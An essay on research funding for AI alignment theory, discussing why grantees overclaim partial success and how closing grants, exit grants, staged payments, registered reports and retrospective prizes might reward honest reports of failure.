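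The story of Alice and Bob convincingly explains how selection could work, but its examples don't support it well. Bob's subject is debate, where Barnes and Christiano's report of an obstacle eventually led to strong theorems. Alice gives up on a problem that ARC kept working on, and ARC has since partly recovered from heavy criticism. These cases suggest that a few months is too soon to tell whether someone is looking in the right place, though they don't show that Wentworth is wrong about the field as a whole.

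### What the field loses

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) said that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning no reliable way to retain what it learned. There was no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned and why. Without that knowledge, people can avoid dead ends only by luck or by knowing the right person. A commenter under Wentworth's post recalled that cognitive neuroscientists took a while to discover how much effort they were wasting on repeating studies that others had tried and never reported.

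A more recent forum discussion shows that the record is still uncertain, even to people who follow the field closely. Someone asked which alignment ideas the field had roughly abandoned and suggested six. The first reply asked whether this meant ideas that people had been right to abandon, or just ideas that nobody seemed to be working on. Others disputed several items on the list. One said that a method called market making was no more abandoned than debate was, and that the real trouble was how hard it is to get any such method to work.

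Newcomers are worse off because they mostly know an agenda from its founding documents, which describe it at its most hopeful. These documents look the same after the researchers have lost faith, unless someone adds a warning, as Turner did. Reports of partial success also suggest that the agenda is going well and could use more people. A newcomer may then spend a first grant learning the methods of a plan that its originators have privately given up on, and whoever compiles the next reading list may include the result as further progress.

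Outsiders can fix only some of this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third edition of the survey, tracks ideas that didn't work out and has a "Graveyard" section for agendas known to be inactive. But its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and admitted that they mostly captured work already clear enough for a paper. One organisation wrote in to say that the review gave nonexistent titles for three of its publications and listed a critique that did not exist. Coefficient Giving funded the survey, so it was paying outsiders to piece together information that its own grantees could sometimes have supplied in a paragraph.

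Funders who want to compare agendas mostly have to rely on what grantees tell them. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund, who once said the fund had little time for follow-up, expected to look closely at past grants when the same people applied again. This focuses the review on cases where it can inform a funding decision. However, people who quit after a failure are never checked, and those who reapply have the strongest reason to make their last grant look good.

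Suppose two agendas have each received four grants and gone equally badly. The candid team has sent three failure reports and one report of modest progress, while the optimistic team has sent four partial-success reports. A funder who trusts both teams will move money to the optimistic team, and one who trusts neither can't rank them.

The discussion of Wentworth's post contains a disagreement of this sort. One participant judged that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked like a good contribution to the main problem. Another thought that more than 90% of the money for solving that problem went to people who didn't seriously claim their research would help with it. They were partly talking about different people, but an outsider has no good way to tell how much of the disagreement this explains.

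### When partial success is the right description

Side results can be worth having even if the main aim was out of reach. One of the six supposedly abandoned ideas was the *quantiliser*, an AI that picks at random from the better options in a range of fairly safe behaviour, instead of choosing the single best option. A participant in the discussion pointed out that AI developers now do something close to this. When they train a language model with rewards, they often penalise it for straying too far from how it behaved before. They adopted the penalty mainly because the model's output otherwise became incoherent, and seldom for safety. A researcher who had dismissed quantilisers entirely would have missed a use for them.

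Early verdicts can also be wrong, and some research takes a long time to show results. Another commenter gave the example of Einstein, who took about ten years to get from a first idea to a finished theory. If a funder had demanded a verdict at the end of every grant, Einstein would have had to report failure several times. Someone replied that it is hard to know whom to fund if good work cannot be assessed for years, but offered no solution.

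A researcher in this position can report partial success accurately, without either declaring failure or hiding it, by writing something like "We have not reached the main aim, we proved two lemmas that are useful elsewhere, and we still give the approach a 15% chance." This isn't an overclaim, because it makes clear that the main aim is still unmet. A funder can disagree with the 15% estimate and still reward the researcher for reporting the result accurately.

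Declaring failure can also do harm. One commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, thought that when MIRI effectively declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach similar to agent foundations was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also sapped people's motivation, since there seemed to be little point in working hard if MIRI was right. The commenter regretted the effect because they thought any serious approach to alignment would need the broad goals of agent foundations.

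If this is what happened, many readers drew a conclusion that MIRI's December 2020 statement didn't support, since the statement concerned only the programme that began in 2017. But Soares hadn't said where that programme failed, so readers couldn't tell which related ideas had the same flaw.

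## Grant terms that make an early, honest stop worthwhile

A funder can decide how much money a researcher loses by giving up on an idea, even if it can't make giving up pleasant. The most direct way to reduce the loss is a *closing grant*, which pays a researcher or organisation to end a project in good order, write it up and find other work.

### How large a closing grant should be

In the invented example where a renewal is worth 100, a researcher whose agenda has failed can expect 50 from overclaiming and 30 from admitting the failure. A closing grant therefore has to be worth more than 20 to make honesty the better choice. It should also be worth less than 30, because a researcher with real progress can expect 60 from reporting it accurately and 30 plus the closing grant from declaring failure. A closing grant of 40 would make declaring failure worth 70, and the funder would be paying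 people to abandon work that was going well.

If the renewal lasts a year and its value is mostly salary, the range is roughly ten to sixteen weeks' pay.

The limits depend on how often people get caught. Let a be the renewal rate after an admitted failure, b the rate after a report of partial success, V the value of a renewal, d the chance that somebody catches an overclaim, and L the damage this does to the researcher. The closing grant C then has to satisfy

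(b − a)V − dL < C < (b − a)V

The distance between the limits is dL, the average loss from overclaiming, which is 10 in the example. If nobody catches overclaims, the limits coincide and no closing grant works, because any sum that persuades people to report a failure will also tempt people whose work is succeeding to report one. Funders therefore can't replace checking reports with closing grants.

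The upper limit on the closing grant is probably less strict in practice. To claim the grant, someone whose agenda is working would have to invent an obstacle that could fool an expert, and many theorists care too much about a promising idea to drop it for three months' pay. Unfortunately, the same attachment may keep them working on a failing idea even when the grant is, in theory, large enough to make stopping worthwhile.

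### Exit grants

Open Philanthropy has made several *exit grants*, which are final grants made with notice that the recipient should not expect more of the same kind. In 2020 it recommended $375,000 to cover about a year of operations at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, publishes similar announcements. Its *Center for AI Safety* (2023) describes a grant of $1,866,559 to a research and advocacy group, also for about a year, and its *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) describes a grant of $423,500 for work on AI policy. None of the three announcements gives a reason for the exit.

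A funder can end its support for part of an organisation's work and keep funding the rest. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023), the organisation behind LessWrong received $2.59 million over two years for the site and for exploring new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for its other work. A theory group with one failed agenda and one promising one could use the same arrangement.

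A funder can also support an organisation again after an exit grant. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists a $700,000 grant for a summer programme in 2022, two years after the exit grant.

Funders also leave for reasons unrelated to failure. Open Philanthropy made a $150,000 exit grant to a group that wanted to improve how science works. It explained that it had paid less attention to the subject than it expected and did not feel able to evaluate the group properly (quoted in *Future of Research* on Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records). In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking (*An update from Good Ventures*).

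This variety helps recipients, since outsiders can't assume that an exit grant means bad work. But it also means exit grants do little to reward honesty. The funder decides when to make one, and the recipient gets the money whether or not it explains what went wrong. Because nobody can claim an exit grant by declaring failure, a full year's money does no harm here, even though it is far above the model's upper limit. A closing grant that researchers can ask for has to be smaller.

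The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, gives departing grantees at least a year of funding that is as flexible as possible. One of its leaders wrote that a funder also owes them plenty of notice, recognition of their achievements, and an extremely clear message that it will not renew the grant. It is hard to tell how well such exits go. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) found that foundations and nonprofits experienced them differently, but only 17 of the 134 foundations and 26 of the 273 nonprofits it invited completed the survey.

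### Funding a person across projects

A funder can also pay a researcher whose judgement it trusts and let them change projects. Abram Demski, who lost his job at MIRI in 2024, found a private donor willing to do roughly this. He published the details in *Understanding Trust*, a public grant application on Manifund.

Demski could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and asked for 60% of that, or $124,800 a year. Health insurance for himself and a dependant brought the total to $144,000. The donor was giving $100,000, which Demski thought he could live on with some compromises. Settling on a way to transfer the money took about six months and some lawyers' fees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given him $10,000 while it considered a larger application, which it then rejected. Small supporters were contributing about $2,000 a month.

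His main subject was *tiling*, the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself would choose to keep certain properties, such as its safety constraints. He knew of nobody else still working on it except his own students. He estimated a 75% chance that he would spend at least 60% of his time on tiling over the next year, and warned donors that he might change his priorities.

If tiling had turned out to be hopeless in March, Demski could have said so and started on something else in April without losing his income. In the model, this arrangement raises the renewal rate after an admitted failure closer to the rate after partial success, which removes most of the reason to overclaim. But a persuasive or well-connected person can stay funded for years while one idea after another fails. Someone like Richard Möhn, who knew few of the people making decisions, may never get this kind of funding.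 A funder can reduce the risk of funding repeated failures by looking at how quickly a researcher noticed earlier ones and whether they had predicted any of them.

Demski also promised to return part of the money if he took another job during the grant. This is fair to donors, but a general rule like this would discourage researchers from stopping early. Someone who discovers six months into a one-year grant that the agenda has failed, and leaves, gives up six months' pay that they could have kept by staying quiet until the end. Funders can avoid this by letting researchers spend the remaining months on a write-up and a new idea, which costs no more than funding the failed agenda for those months.

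The results so far are good. By January 2026 Demski had taught four students, two of whom co-authored a paper on tiling, and had published a second paper extending it. He had also secured funding for 2025 and 2026. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile on the MATS training programme's site, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, the network for former MIRI researchers.

### Signs of failure and staged payments

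Manifund asks applicants for the most likely causes of failure. Demski answered that progress had been slow and might remain slow, and that abstract research often takes decades to become useful. The answer was candid, but it included no date or result to look for, so a donor could not use it to tell after a year whether the research was failing.

Another part of Demski's request would have made a better test. He believed he was close to combining updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice, with uncertainty about mathematical facts, although many earlier attempts had failed. A donor could have asked how likely he was to finish within a year, and how much confidence in the approach he would lose if he didn't.

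Applicants can game this term by naming signs that are too vague to recognise or that will never appear. The funder can ask how likely each sign would be if the agenda were sound and if it weren't. "No published paper within a year" might be about equally likely in both cases, which would make it useless as a sign of failure.

Staged payments let a funder learn more before it commits most of the money. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million to let AI agents deal securely with one another, began with short exploratory projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Stages also give the funder a convenient point to stop, as ARIA did when it cancelled the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI. A short first stage can also lead to something much larger. Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, started as a planned six-month project, according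 to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*.

But each stage also gives researchers another reason to exaggerate. A two-year theory grant with four stages has three decisions about whether to continue funding, and if each depends on a new result, sensible people will choose problems that produce results every six months. The best objection to milestones is that they can change the research this way even when everyone is honest. For open-ended theory, it would be safer for the funder to release the next payment when the team gives a clear account of what it has ruled out and why it still wants to continue. Some teams would keep going too long under this rule, but the funder could still refuse to pay when the account is poor.

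### What registered reports achieved

Psychology journals have tried promising publication before anyone knows the result. In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the question, theory and methods before the study begins. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the paper whether or not the hypotheses hold up. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that reviewers of the finished paper check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They can't reconsider whether the study was worth doing.

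*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The journals' promise may not explain the whole difference, because nobody assigned studies to one format or the other at random. In an earlier version of the analysis, Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* (2019), 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous work, while none of the ordinary papers did. Among the 26 registered reports that were original studies, 54% had positive results, which is still far below the rate for ordinary papers, though the sample is small. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170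 registered reports with two similar ordinary papers. Among those that stated hypotheses, the median share of hypotheses fully supported by the results was 25% in registered reports and 67% in ordinary papers.

Careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. Chambers and Tzavella also suggest that authors may test riskier hypotheses when they know the journal will publish their paper. This would complicate the comparison, but a funder who wants more high-risk projects should welcome it.

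Some funders have tied their grants to Registered Reports. *A qualitative analysis of stakeholder experiences with Registered Reports Funding Partnerships* (Drax, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers six partnerships between a funder and a journal, one of which had not yet opened. The funder's role ranged from suggesting the format to requiring the journal's acceptance before releasing any money. Lack of evidence was one of the main themes in the 32 interviews, so nobody yet knows whether these partnerships improve on ordinary grants.

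A funder could make the same promise in a theory grant. The funder and researcher would agree at the start on the question, why it matters and what each possible outcome would imply, and the funder would pay the last instalment for a report that answers the question, whatever the answer is. To guard against poor work, journals can also set quality checks in advance, as long as these don't depend on the main result, and reject a study that fails them. A theory grant could similarly name two test problems, and the funder would make the final payment only if the report contained a serious attempt at each.

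The fixed plan is harder for theorists to copy. A psychologist can list the participants and statistical tests beforehand, but a theorist can't list the lemmas, and often makes progress by changing the question, as ARC did when it adopted the goal of competing with sampling. Chambers and Tzavella acknowledge that registered reports are not designed for purely exploratory research. Theorists could keep a dated record of each change of aim and the reason for it. This record gives weaker protection than a fixed plan, because a reader has to judge whether each change was a discovery or a retreat. The initial review also typically delays a study by several months, which is hard for a theorist living from grant to grant.

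### Paying for the report itself

Some people who give up on an agenda don't want a renewal. Wentworth's Alice would have needed weeks to write up what she had learned, and nobody was paying her for that time. A funder can set aside the last month or two of salary at the start and pay it on receipt of a final report. This wouldn't favor honest reports over overclaiming ones, since both earn the money, but it would pay people like Alice for the time they need to write.

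Money may not be enough even then. Demski wanted to publish recordings of his lectures on tiling and arranged for someone to edit them, but he disliked listening to himself so much that he struggled even to review the edits. He eventually began posting the lectures with very little editing. A funder could pay someone to interview a researcher like him and write the report.

Funders could also offer prizes for retrospectives. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records $75,000 from Open Philanthropy for a contest seeking ideas on how to design an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. But if researchers had a one-in-ten chance of winning, a retrospective prize would have to be worth more than 200, or two full renewals, to outweigh the advantage of overclaiming. Judges might also prefer a dramatic story to a useful one. A prize would work better for established researchers who have already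 moved on and need only a small push.

Paying after the fact lets a funder wait to see which work was useful. Christiano and Vitalik Buterin proposed versions of this that grew into the idea of an *impact market*, in which investors fund a project now and receive a share of any reward a larger funder later gives it for its results. Manifund's founders set it up to create such markets and began with small forecasting projects. According to *What happened to impact markets*, by one of the founders, these tests "didn't pan out" because the arrangements were too complicated for the sums involved and too few people had the skill to pick projects. When the same founder proposed a session on impact markets at a 2026 conference, with Christiano among the speakers, nobody signed up. Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy at scale, and plans demonstrations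 with pretend money.

A funder can also pay for past work. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support* lists a $39,000 Manifund grant, mostly for work already done on how to communicate AI safety and partly to support a career change. The grant resembles a closing grant paid late, although the work wasn't theoretical.

The usefulness of a failure report is hard to measure. Manifund gives some individuals budgets to distribute, and the leading example in its *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* is $143,000 that several of them gave Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on the whole scheme. Manifund picked out these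 successes itself and measures them by how much money came later. By that measure, a six-month project that ended with an excellent explanation of why it failed would be worth nothing.

Asking researchers which reports had changed their plans would be fairer. Barnes and Christiano's account of the obstacle in debate would probably do well by that measure, but it took about five years to lead to the prover-estimator protocol, and few people between jobs could wait that long for payment.

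### Whether funders would want to pay

Funders with many good applicants may see no reason to fund people who are stopping. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) reports an acceptance rate of 37.4% for the preceding sixteen months, so a closing grant could easily have taken money from a new project.

Closing grants add less to the funder's costs than they seem to if overclaiming is common. In the example of 100 grants, the funder makes 48 renewals after reports of partial success, 36 of them by mistake, and another 6 after the 20 admitted failures, at a total cost of 5,400. Suppose a closing grant of 25 persuades all 80 researchers with failed agendas to report honestly. The funder then makes 36 renewals in total and pays 80 closing grants, which costs 5,600. For about 4% more, it gets 80 failure reports instead of 20 and stops renewing failed agendas by mistake. This assumes that everyone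 responds to the incentive, which they won't, and that the funder would otherwise keep believing reports of partial success. A funder who already ignores such reports has less to gain.

Paying for failure reports could also lead people to stop after a few weeks of difficulty because stopping has become comfortable. Funders can limit this by paying only after an outside expert has restated the obstacle, or the smallest problem the team could not solve, and by allowing each researcher one closing grant every few years. It is less likely that someone would propose a hopeless idea and do very little work just to collect the closing grant, because they would first have to win the original grant, and the closing grant would add only a quarter of a renewal to it.
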